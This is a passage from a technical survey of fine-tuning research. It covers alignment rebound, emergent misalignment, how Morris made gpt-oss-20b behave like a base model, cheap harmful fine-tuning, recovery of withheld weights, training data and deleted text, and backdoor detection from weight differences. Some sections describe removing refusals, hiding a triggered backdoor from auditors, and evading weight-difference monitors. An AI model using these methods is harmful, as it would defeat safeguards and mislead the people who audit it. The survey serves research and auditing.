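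The proof represents each dataset as a tree of possible texts and assumes that larger models can learn the tree to a greater depth. It also assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts account for most of the total. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory. A more serious problem is that the theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together. Developers train on them one after another, so the pretraining data no longer influences the updates during fine-tuning. The theorem therefore doesn't show that real models rebound, and the case for elasticity depends mostly on the experiments.

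### Tests of resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They had each checkpoint answer a set of new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when they trained a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers, which they take as evidence that undoing alignment is easier than doing it.

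The gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and most of the gaps for the Llama-2 models on the safety dataset were below 0.01. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier checkpoints may have produced text that is easier for any model to learn. Even the earliest checkpoint had already been trained on a third of the fine-tuning data, so the experiment doesn't test a return to the base model.

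To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started with better scores but lost them faster and ended up worse. The decline slowed after a sharp initial drop. Ji and colleagues interpret the drop as rebound and the slowdown as resistance, since by then the model should be close to its pretrained distribution.

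The test was repeated on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and on versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The scores of larger models, and of those with more pretraining, dropped faster at first and more slowly later. This fits the theory, which predicts that more pretraining data creates a stronger pull toward base behaviour. But larger models may learn faster from any examples, safe or unsafe, and scores level off once a model has learned most of what it can from the unsafe data. The test scored the models' replies and did not measure how far each model was from its base model, so it can't distinguish a return to base behaviour from ordinary learning of unsafe behaviour.

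Bach and colleagues did measure that distance. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples from the Dolly instruction dataset, selecting either the examples with the largest *gradients* (those that would change the weights most), examples with middling gradients, or a random sample. The attack success rates below are for AdvBench.

| Model and examples | KL from pretrained model | KL from aligned model | Attack success rate |
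|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

The models that became less safe also ended up closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But even the least safe Llama model remained much closer to the aligned version than to the pretrained one.

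The cause may also have little to do with safety. The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification, and those answers clash with an aligned model's wordy style. Learning to give short answers could bring a model closer to its base version and weaken its refusals as a side effect. Bach and colleagues checked whether these examples push the weights towards their pretrained values. They found a weak tendency in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers, and call this evidence preliminary.

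### Emergent misalignment as a return to the base model

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Giordani proposes that the fine-tuning wears away the earlier alignment and brings back the base model's behaviour, rather than producing anything new.

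Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after fine-tuning on insecure code. All three processed a reply in which an assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The instruction-tuned model gave the words lower and lower probabilities as the reply became more unethical. The base and insecure-code models gave them much higher probabilities, which changed in very similar ways over the course of the reply. After "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model gave high probability to words such as "help", while the other two spread their probability across a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase".

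This main comparison uses a single reply, although Giordani reports that the pattern holds across datasets. The result also fits other explanations, because a model that had learned to play a villain would give those words a high probability too.

The evidence from model activations is broader. Giordani averaged the difference between the base and instruction-tuned models' activations on insecure code, then measured where the model fine-tuned on insecure code lay along that direction. Its activations were close to the instruction-tuned model's in early layers and drifted towards the base model's in deeper layers. But measuring along one direction can't show whether the activations also moved in other directions. The test texts were also the kind of code on which the model had been fine-tuned, so the drift might reflect a change in how it handles code more than a change in its values.

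Giordani also compared the insecure code with identical code that a user had requested for teaching purposes. The two sets produced gradients that were unrelated or pointed in opposite directions, which Giordani takes as a sign that the model responds to the apparent intent. But Giordani had first subtracted a shared average from the gradients. This automatically places two distinct groups on opposite sides of the average, which may explain some of the opposition.

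### The persona explanation

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) offers a different account. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. Bad advice and insecure code are more typical of a bad character, so fine-tuning on them strengthens that character, and the model then also answers unrelated questions as that character. The character comes from pretraining, and fine-tuning makes it the default assistant.

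The main evidence is a pattern in GPT-4o's activations called the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it became more active in every misaligned model in the study. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made such answers less frequent.

Both accounts predict that harmful text becomes more probable, but they disagree about models that never had safety training. If misalignment were only the loss of that training, a helpful-only model should already be misaligned, and fine-tuning should not make it worse. Wang and colleagues tested a helpful-only GPT-4o, which scored 7% on their misalignment measure because of a few narrow problems rather than general misalignment. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice made it about as misaligned as the safety-trained version given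 the same fine-tuning. In similar experiments with reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the reversion account. It does not exclude a broader form, because a helpful-only model has still learned to be an assistant, and fine-tuning could be weakening that behaviour.

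In its broader form, elasticity predicts that training on almost any small dataset will pull a model back toward base behaviour. Control experiments with harmless code test this prediction. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on either secure or insecure code with the same training method. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better alignment.

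| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code did no damage to the GPT models and some damage to the Qwen models. A general tendency to revert toward base behaviour could explain the Qwen losses, but insecure code did much more harm in all four models. The content of the training data evidently matters more than further training itself.

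The misaligned models also kept abilities that a base model tends to lack. In Costa and Vicente's tests, none of the four showed a detectable loss on a broad knowledge benchmark after training on insecure code, and GPT-4o still followed the instructions in all 300 trials of a simple lookup task. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that training a model to adopt a character preserved its general abilities while changing its behaviour in many contexts. A complete return to the base model is therefore very unlikely, but a partial return limited to values is possible.

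Evidence from reversing the damage is less clear. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment with 35 training steps on secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Neither dataset teaches safety directly, so the misaligned model had probably kept its original alignment. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that similarly fast recovery in its own experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training replies. With the lengths evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also found no stable internal sign of the change.

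Costa and Vicente suggest that the model's ability to portray distinct characters also deteriorates. They had each model answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. The share of GPT-4o's answers at the extreme ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, compared with 48% after training on secure code. They did not test the original base models, so the change could be new damage or a return to an earlier state.

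Overall, the persona account explains more of the evidence. A direct test would be to ask the base model, the model trained on secure code and the model trained on insecure code the same questions, with examples in the base model's prompt to get it to hold a conversation. If the malicious answers are a return to base behaviour, the base model should give them about as often as the insecure-code model does.

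### How Jack Morris made gpt-oss-20b act like a base model

OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, but did not release their base models. OpenAI post-trained both with supervised fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss*. Within two weeks of the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a version of the smaller model that behaves like a base model.

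VentureBeat (2025) reports that Morris first tried to get base behaviour through prompts, which did not work. A conversation with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led to another approach. If most of the pretrained knowledge is still in the weights, a small change might restore the old way of writing. Morris's model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, describes a LoRA adapter in three of the model's layers, with 60,162,048 trainable parameters, or about 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. Morris trained the adapter to predict ordinary web text without chat formatting, then merged it into the weights.

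Web text replaced the missing teacher model. A model that predicts next tokens as well as possible has the lowest possible KL divergence from its training text. The original base model was trained the same way, so training the tuned model on similar text should move it back toward base behaviour. Morris used at most about 200 million tokens, compared with trillions in a typical pretraining run, which is far too few to give a model most of the world knowledge it has.

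The resulting model writes like a base model. Given "What is the capital of France?", it continues with more quiz questions, such as "Who is the president of Peru?". It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried, and gave instructions that the tuned model would refuse to give.

Morris claims to have recovered the base model's "distribution" with "some error", not its weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error without the real base model. Morris's choice of text must have introduced some of it, because OpenAI says its own training data focused on science, coding and general knowledge, while Morris used general web pages. The book passages show that memorised text survived post-training, but not that the model gives it the same probabilities as the base model did.

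The retrained model also keeps much of its assistant behaviour. It sometimes responds like a polite chatbot when a prompt is laid out as a conversation, and it still reasons through problems in the original chat format, though less well. So the knowledge is largely original, while the base-like behaviour is an imitation that works best on plain text. Morris planned to apply the method to Qwen's instruction-tuned models. Qwen has published base versions of many of them, so a comparison could show how close the imitation is.

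The imitation would be a poor substitute for the pre-safety checkpoint in the comparisons described earlier. Subtracting its weights from those of gpt-oss-20b would give the negative of Morris's adapter, which changes only three layers, and would not show where OpenAI's safety training changed the model. The log-probability ratio would likewise measure the effect of Morris's training rather than OpenAI's.

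### Ordinary harmful fine-tuning is much cheaper

Morris's training took four days on eight Nvidia H200 processors, or 768 processor-hours, which would cost about $2,300 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. An attacker who only wants harmful answers can get them for far less, without a base model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) spent less than $0.20 to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The table gives the share of 330 harmful requests whose answers GPT-4 gave the highest harm score. Before fine-tuning, this share ranged from 0% to 5.5%, depending on the model and system prompt.

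| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful answers | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful answers | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient new identity | 87.3% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset | 31.8% | 16.1% |

Training Llama-2 on ten harmful answers took just five weight updates. Gong, Ran and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B showed that later models have not been much harder to attack. Training on harmless data also still weakens safety. In Bach and colleagues' tests, training on randomly chosen harmless examples raised attack success from 2.1% to 12.7% on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% on Llama-3.1-8B.

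OpenAI also used harmful fine-tuning to estimate the danger from gpt-oss-120b. It trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method. OpenAI wanted to raise the model's dangerous skills as well as remove its refusals, and copying a base model would not raise those skills.

Safety data can reduce the effect of the attack. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals into the 100 harmful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. But an attacker can also use refusals to hide the attack. The researchers added three trigger words to each harmful request in the training data and left the refused requests unchanged. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of those with the trigger, so an auditor who tested only plain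 requests would have seen few harmful answers.

An attacker using a company's fine-tuning service must also get the training data past its filters. None of the filters that Qi and colleagues tried flagged the ten identity examples, which contain nothing openly harmful. Web text and harmless replies from a base model would presumably pass too, and this may be the main practical reason to train towards base behaviour. But judging by the Alpaca results, harmless data is likely to remove far fewer refusals than ten carefully written examples.

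## Reconstructing withheld weights, training data and deleted text

Jack Morris's version of gpt-oss-20b writes like a base model, but its weights are not the ones OpenAI withheld. In some cases an attacker can recover what was actually withheld. Fine-tuning trains a starting set of weights on data to produce a final set, and withholding any one of these three protects it only if it can't be worked out from the others. Researchers have recovered base weights from several tuned models, approximated training data from a base model and its tuned version, and extracted deleted text by comparing a model before and after the deletion.

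### Base weights from several tuned releases

Suppose a developer keeps a base model private but publishes several versions of it, each fine-tuned with LoRA. Release number i then has the weights

Wᵢ = W_base + Mᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the low-rank change, with at most r pieces in its singular value decomposition. The developer publishes only the sums. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, separate them with a method called Spectral DeTuning. It takes the average of the releases as a first estimate of the base and then repeats two steps:

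1. Subtract the current estimate from each release and keep the r largest pieces of the remainder. These are the estimated changes.
2. Subtract each estimated change from its release and average the results. This is the new estimate of the base.

The attacker needs no training data and doesn't have to run the model. An attacker who doesn't know the rank r can estimate it by subtracting one release's weights from another's, because the base weights cancel out and leave only the two low-rank changes.

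For example, suppose a 3 by 3 matrix has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, and three releases each add 9 to one of those entries. The pieces of such a matrix are its diagonal entries, so the largest piece is the entry furthest from zero.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True base | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Release A | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| Release B | 2 | 13 | 6 |
| Release C | 2 | 4 | 15 |
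| First estimate (average) | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| After one round | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| After two rounds | 2.33 | 4.33 | 6.33 |
| After five rounds | 2.01 | 4.01 | 6.01 |

Subtracting the first estimate from release A leaves (6, −3, −3). The method treats the 6 as the effect of fine-tuning, and removing it from release A gives (5, 4, 6) as an estimate of the base. Doing the same for B and C and averaging the three estimates gives (3, 5, 7). Each round cuts the error to a third.

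With fewer releases, the answer would be ambiguous. Release A alone could be the base itself, with no fine-tuning. Even A and B together allow a wrong answer, because a base of (11, 13, 6) explains both with a change of −9 to a single entry. Release C rules this out because it differs from (11, 13, 6) in all three entries. In principle, three releases are enough if their changes are unrelated and r is at most a third of the matrix's width, but in practice the method needs more.

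Horwitz and colleagues tested it on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral-7B. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error in the weights, averaged over layers. A drop of 2 means the typical error is ten times smaller.

| Model | Releases used | Error of one release | Error of their average | Error of Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
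| Mistral-7B, SFT versions | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO versions | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The typical error for Stable Diffusion is about a billionth per weight. The recovered model's images were almost identical to the original's, with a distance of 0.009 on a standard measure of visual similarity, compared with 0.514 for a single tuned release. The method can recover Mistral's weights in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

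These conditions were more favourable than an attacker would usually find. Hobbyists had made the Stable Diffusion versions, but the researchers made all the Mistral versions themselves, training each on a random 80% of the same data. They knew of no developer that had published several LoRA-aligned versions of one foundation model. They didn't test whether the recovered models gave harmful answers, although with errors this small the models should behave almost exactly like the originals.

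Higher ranks make recovery harder. In one test on an image classifier with five releases, the error was −15.6 at rank 8 but −4.8 at rank 32. Rounding could also make recovery harder, because the rounding error may be as large as a small fine-tuning change. Altaf (2026) points out in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that developers usually publish weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. The tiny errors in the table suggest that Horwitz and colleagues used more precise weights.

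The method fails on fully fine-tuned models because the weight change is no longer low-rank. Altaf fully fine-tuned a small Qwen model on instructions and counted the components of the weight difference that were at least 1% as large as the largest. The count was 97% of the maximum possible, compared with 99.6% for random noise. The largest component was much stronger than in noise, but many weak components made up most of the difference. Thirteen published model pairs, with up to 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

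If the rank r of the fine-tuning change can be as large as the matrix allows, any matrix of the same size could be the base, because some permitted change would turn it into the released matrix. An attacker therefore can't identify the base from one fully fine-tuned release, or from several without knowing something else about the changes. Horwitz and colleagues leave this case open and expect it to be the hardest.

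They also knew of no defence against their attack. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, have since proposed one for models that run on phones. It removes the few largest components from each base matrix, moves them into the LoRA adapters, and keeps part of each adapter as a key in secure hardware. Spectral DeTuning could not recover Stable Diffusion's weights from the protected files, though it defeated two simpler schemes. Ahn and colleagues claim practical resistance, not cryptographic security. Their scheme can't help a developer who publishes complete working models, because the attack needs nothing else.

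### Training data from a base model and a tuned model

Many developers publish both base and tuned weights but keep the tuning data private. Jack Morris worked on recovering such data before he made gpt-oss-20b-base. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for public texts that would affect the base model in much the same way as the private ones.

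Their method, SELECT, uses the gradient of the training loss, which shows how training on a given text would change the weights. Texts that resemble the real tuning data should push the base model towards the tuned one. This suggests scoring each candidate text x by

score(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ) · (θ_tuned − θ),

where ℓ is the loss and θ is either the base model's weights or a point on the line between the two models. The score is high when a training step on x would move the weights in the right direction. For classification tasks, the tuned model supplies the label for each text.

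Taking the highest-scoring texts works badly because they are too similar to each other. If the developer trained the model to sort news into four topics, the best matches might nearly all be about sport. SELECT instead adds texts one at a time, accounting for the combined gradient of those already chosen. It uses only the last layer's gradients to save computation.

The researchers tested the method by training a new model on 1,000 selected texts and comparing it with one trained on the real data. They used GPT-2 for the classification tasks. For the Llama models, the table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

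| Task | Random texts | SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web text, Llama-3.2-1B | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Web text, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

On the news task, taking the highest-scoring texts gave only 48.0%, worse than choosing at random. SELECT did much better, but it found useful substitutes more than the original data. Its texts scored 1.07 on a measure of distance from the real news data, compared with 1.11 for random texts, while 1,000 genuine examples would score about 0.69. The gradients added little for the smaller Llama model, where choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, almost the same as SELECT. The results improved when the candidate pool contained more of the real data, so an attacker might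 be able to find leaked training examples in a public collection.

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) try to recover only the proportions of different categories of training data. They create 15 intermediate models by interpolating between the base and the tuned model, then measure how strongly sample texts from each category push each intermediate model towards the tuned one. A small neural network, trained on other models whose data mixtures are known, converts these measurements into proportions.

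Averaged over four datasets, WARP's estimates were off by 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT, an older language model, and by 10.4 points for GPT-2. Guessing equal proportions was off by 15.4 points. A simpler method, which counts the sample texts that the tuned model predicts much better than the base model does, was off by 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2. Without its trained network, WARP was off by 8.6 points for BERT and 12.7 for GPT-2, so it did worse than the simpler method on BERT.

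Both teams tested their methods on news, encyclopedia entries, reviews, web passages and similar material, not on safety data. An attacker would learn little from recovering the refusals, since anyone can get them by prompting the tuned model. Knowing which requests the developer trained the model to refuse might be more useful, and an auditor might want to know how much of the training dealt with safety. Finding out either would require separating the effects of safety training from those of the rest of post-training. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it has no fixed set of answers to recover. Huang and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on large models with several training stages.

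Both methods also need the true starting checkpoint, which may not be the one the developer presents as the base. Altaf found that the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B has a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main published base model, so the two are unrelated. The SFT version's similarity to a checkpoint on a separate branch of the base model's release was 0.995. The difference between the unrelated models was about as concentrated in its strongest direction as a real fine-tuning change, so measuring that concentration alone would not have shown that the base model was the wrong one.

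### Deleted text from the versions before and after unlearning

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data deleted. The most thorough way to remove data from a model is *exact unlearning*, which means retraining the model without it. The retrained model can't have memorised the deleted text, but comparing the model with its earlier version can still reveal that text.

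For example, suppose a company publishes the average salary of ten employees, £50,000. One of them asks the company to remove their data, so it publishes the correct average for the other nine, £48,000. Neither average reveals anyone's salary on its own, but together they show that the tenth employee earns 10 × 50,000 − 9 × 48,000 = £68,000. The subtraction works because the company removed that employee's data completely.

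The same is true of linear regression. Let X contain the inputs of the remaining examples, and let β₊ and β₋ be the model's parameters with and without the deleted example (x, y). Then

XᵀX(β₊ − β₋) = x · (y − xᵀβ₊).

The right-hand side is the deleted input x multiplied by a single number, so the change in the parameters reveals x except for its scale. An attacker who doesn't have X can estimate XᵀX from similar public data. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) used public data to reconstruct deleted examples from simple models after full retraining. Their reconstructions were closer to the originals than those from the baseline methods in every setting they tested.

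Language models have no such simple formula, but *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that comparing a model before and after an update reveals detailed information about changes in the training data. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to extract deleted text, with a method called *reversed model guidance*. The method picks each token using the formula for emulated disalignment, with the earlier model in place of the base model and the retrained model in place of the tuned model.

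Suppose a deleted medical record says that a patient has asthma, and the attacker supplies the beginning of the record.

| | "asthma" | "diabetes" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before deletion | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Probability after deletion | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| p_before² / p_after (α = 1) | 1.8 | 0.31 |

The earlier model alone would choose "diabetes", but the comparison favours "asthma" because the deletion made that word less likely. The method also ignores tokens that have a negligible probability under the earlier model, which keeps the text fluent. The attacker loses little by ignoring them, since the earlier model has memorised some of the deleted text.

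Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on each of three datasets, then fine-tuned fresh copies on the same data with a tenth removed. This made the unlearning exact for the fine-tuning stage but not for pretraining. They gave the attack the first half of each deleted passage, or the question from a question-and-answer pair, and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Dataset and model | Retrained model alone | Earlier model alone | Both |
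|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies, Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers, Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The retrained models reproduced almost none of the deleted text, so the deletion worked for each new model taken alone. The earlier model already leaked seriously, and comparing it with the retrained model raised recovery by a further 2.5 to 12.3 percentage points, a leak that exists only because of the deletion. In a test on synthetic patient records, where the attacker might know a patient's name, date of birth and visit date, exact recovery rose from 14% with the earlier model alone to 21% with both.

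The gain from the comparison shrank when the original model had trained for longer and memorised more, because it could then reproduce more of the text on its own. The gain was also smaller for unlearning methods that save compute by adjusting the existing model instead of retraining it. On the author biographies with Phi-1.5, the comparison raised recovery from 7.0% to between 7.3% and 9.0% for these methods, compared with 12.0% for exact retraining. These methods also damaged the model's other knowledge, which made it harder for an attacker to isolate the effect of the deletion.

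Simple defences didn't help much. Adding ten times as much unrelated data as the researchers had deleted reduced recovery only slightly. Adding noise during retraining could remove most of the attack's advantage over the earlier model, but only with so much noise that the retrained model was barely better than the original pretrained one.

Comparing versions can also expose data that nobody asked to delete. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) describes how someone who can query both versions may infer whether other people's examples are in the remaining training data. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls a few data points can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by requesting the deletion of those points, even if the developer retrains perfectly each time.

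### Keeping the earlier version away from attackers

Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model before a deletion can keep the earlier version indefinitely, but a company that offers its model only through an API can withdraw that version. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) considers a company that takes the original model offline immediately after the update, so that nobody can query both. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker may have saved the earlier model's output probabilities. These are probably much less useful than the model itself, because they cover only the continuations the attacker already tried, and the attack may need others.

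The company may still need the earlier version to prove that it deleted the data. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose measuring how much less probable the deleted text has become, on average per token, and comparing this with the change for retained text. Reversed model guidance amplifies this same gap in log-probability. They argue that the company can safely compute the gap because outsiders see only the deployed system.

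Some unlearning methods leave too small a gap to serve as evidence, so Tiwary and colleagues train the model further to widen it. Their system then drafts each answer with the original model and rejects drafts that show a large gap. In their tests, this made it harder to tell from the answers which data the developer had removed. But the original model still serves users, and its weights still contain the deleted text. Anyone who stole the system's weights would have both versions, and a developer could not safely release them openly.

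Withdrawing the earlier version isn't always enough either. Some unlearning methods train a model to refuse questions about the deleted material, and the refusals reveal the subject. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) identified every deleted subject and reconstructed up to 95% of the questions that the developer had trained the model to refuse. They used only the unlearned model's text replies and a set of questions about data it had retained. Exact retraining doesn't teach the model these refusals, so a developer who retrains and has always kept the earlier version private should be safe from both this attack and reversed model guidance.

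## Auditing a tuned model from its weight changes

The comparison that lets an attacker extract deleted text can also show an auditor what someone added to a model. Suppose a company wants to use a fine-tuned version of Llama that a stranger uploaded. The company can download the original model, but the stranger has not published the training data. If the fine-tuned model contains a backdoor, the company's auditor doesn't know the trigger and has no example of the bad behaviour.

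Many methods for finding unusual behaviour need examples of it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's activations vary most, on a model with a known backdoor. It separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but failed when there were only ten. A real auditor may have none, but can still examine the weight difference, because training changes the weights whether or not the auditor knows the trigger.

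### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan's method has four steps:

1. Compute the weight difference for two matrices per layer, the last one in the attention part and the last one in the MLP part. These write each part's result into the activations that later layers read.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of each difference and keep the 20 largest pieces. The output pattern u of each piece is a direction in which training changed what the layer writes.
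3. Run the tuned model on ordinary conversations. At every token, measure the cosine similarity between the activations and each u, and record the lowest and highest values.
4. Flag any later input that falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

For example, the similarity with one direction might stay between −0.10 and 0.15 in ordinary conversations. If a prompt containing the trigger raises the similarity to 0.40, the monitor flags the prompt, even though it was set up without any information about the trigger.

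A backdoor might be among the largest pieces because every poisoned example contains the trigger. Each training step on an input v changes a matrix by some output pattern times vᵀ, so repeated steps on the same v add up to a single piece. Poisoned examples come fairly close to this case, but the rest of their text varies, so a real backdoor may spread over several pieces.

The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more conversations. The nth ordinary conversation has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations.

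The measured rates were lower. Zhong and Raghunathan tested versions of Llama-2-7B with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests.

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
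| LoRA | A statement of the year | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A topic | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The reinforcement-learning result is the most impressive. Zhong and Raghunathan compared those five models with the Llama-2 base model, so the weight difference included ordinary alignment training as well as the backdoor. A simpler detector, which measures the distance between the two models' activations, caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of the triggered prompts, depending on the model. It can't distinguish a shift caused by the backdoor from one caused by safety training.

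Detection is much weaker in the third row than in the others. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are so common in ordinary conversations that the recorded ranges already covered them. But when they trained another model with rarer trigger words, the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only to 69.7%, so the words' frequency explains little of the shortfall.

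Detection also depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. In an earlier version of the study, the fully fine-tuned models were trained on poorer data and often wrote incoherent text. In those models, the method caught only 56% of the attacks that used two words together, compared with 100% after they were retrained on better data.

An attacker who knows about the method can also evade it. Reordering a model's hidden units leaves its output the same but makes the subtraction meaningless, although the weight difference would be suspiciously large. Training only the matrices that read activations is harder to notice. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that this hides a backdoor from methods that examine only the matrices that write activations.

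### Unlearned topics and public chat models

Unlearning also changes the weights in ways the monitor can detect. The monitor flagged 91.0% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95.4% of harmful questions in a model with circuit breakers. For a model unlearned with RMU, it flagged only 36.2% of questions on the removed topics. False alarms stayed below 2%.

Removing the flagged directions while the model runs can partly undo the unlearning. In the RMU model, this raised accuracy on dangerous biology from 31.2% to 39.7%. Narrower ranges raised it to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning, but also raised false alarms to 8.5%. The circuit-breaker model resisted all ordinary prefilling attacks, but 82.1% of them succeeded once the researchers removed these directions. The Harry Potter model was more resistant. It named the series again but credited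 it to the wrong author.

For a general audit, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.1 then labelled each direction by summarising the conversations with the highest or lowest similarity to it. The labels mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%, so the method found a real habit that the researchers had not known to look for. But it can only find behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger never came up.

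### Finding a trigger without running the model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger itself without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the base model, five clean fine-tunes of it for calibration, and a sixth to subtract from the suspect model. The clean models can be fine-tuned on a different task.

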